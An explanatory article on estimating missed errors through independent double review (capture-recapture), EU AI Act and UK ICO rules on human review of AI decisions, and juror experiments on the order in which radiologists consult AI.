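Two independent readings of the same work offer a way to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Ecologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one reader finds n1 errors and another finds n2, with m errors on both lists. If the readers are independent, the second should find the same share of the first reader's errors (m / n1) as of all the errors in the work (n2 / N). This gives

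N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total. If the readers find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, the total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Between them they found 36, so about four remain. A variant called the Chapman estimate, which copes better with small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives 39.8 here.

Software engineers have long applied this method to inspections. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that they use it to decide whether to continue inspecting. If each inspector finds errors that the others missed, many more probably remain, and if they all find the same ones, few do.

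That reasoning fails when the inspectors find the same errors simply because those errors are easy to find. In the example with easy and hard errors, each reader finds 80 of the 100 errors, and both find the same 73. The formula estimates a total of 87.7 errors. Since the readers find 87 between them, the estimate implies that fewer than one error is left, but 13 are.

Even mild dependence between samples can skew an estimate of how much of the population they caught. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples, in which the second catches 60% of what the first caught and 50% of what it missed. Together, the three samples catch 87.5% of the population, but a method that treats the first two as independent estimates about 95%. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that choosing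 among models cannot remove this bias, because every model assumes something about how the samples depend on each other. It recommends wider confidence intervals based on weaker assumptions.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If six of the first reader's 30 "errors" were sound work that the second reader rightly passed, the estimate should be 24 × 24 / 18 = 32, not 40. Someone should therefore confirm each error before counting it and decide whether differently worded comments describe the same error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that the number of defects in an inspection depends on such human judgments, and that the engineers who introduced the method did not know the true number in the 13 review sessions they studied.

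For AI-assisted work, the estimate is best read as a minimum, once someone has removed the false alarms. If it suggests that many errors remain, the organisation has good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate may only mean that the two readers share the same blind spots, especially if both used the same AI. Each reader must also record their findings before seeing the other's, because otherwise the overlap is meaningless.

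### What the rules require

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

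The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule, along with the other duties for this class of high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The two people may include the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage in the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. One colleague in addition to the user is therefore enough. The article requires separate verification but does not explicitly require that the first person's answer be hidden from the second. An organisation that wants the two checks to be independent should hide it anyway.

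Article 14 requires providers of any high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The experiments with warnings and training showed that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

The EDPS paper goes further than the Act on how to organise a review, but it is not law and offers no legal interpretation. Besides double checking, it recommends outside audits, fake threats like those used in airport screening, and, where time allows, having people record their own decision before they see the system's. It also warns organisations against using human review to excuse deploying a defective system, and against scapegoating the reviewer when the system fails.

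*Human review*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what the ICO's auditors look for. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reason, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. When organisations test a system, they should set a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. They should also be able to review a case again if a reviewer has made a mistake. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", which involves giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Meeting these criteria would produce much of the evidence needed to calculate a miss rate, but would not require a second human reader.

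Draft British guidance on automated decisions may make token review harder to defend. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they involve people. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says that, under the draft, a decision falls outside the rules for solely automated decisions only if a person with real authority understands the basis of the AI's output and can challenge it.

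### How jurors judge the order of reading

The order in which a professional consults an AI could also affect who wins a lawsuit. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it.

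Among participants told about a single reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told about two. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference came from how careful the process seemed. The experiment did not involve a second radiologist, so it does not show whether a colleague's review would protect anyone in court. It also did not test a mistake reinforced by AI, because the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it.

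The study still supports recording a judgment before consulting the AI, for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with an AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". A second reader with that fear might leave an AI's mistake uncorrected. Reading twice takes longer, and Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the time against the legal risk.

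Published error rates may also reduce the fear. In an earlier experiment by the same group, both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, and half the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).
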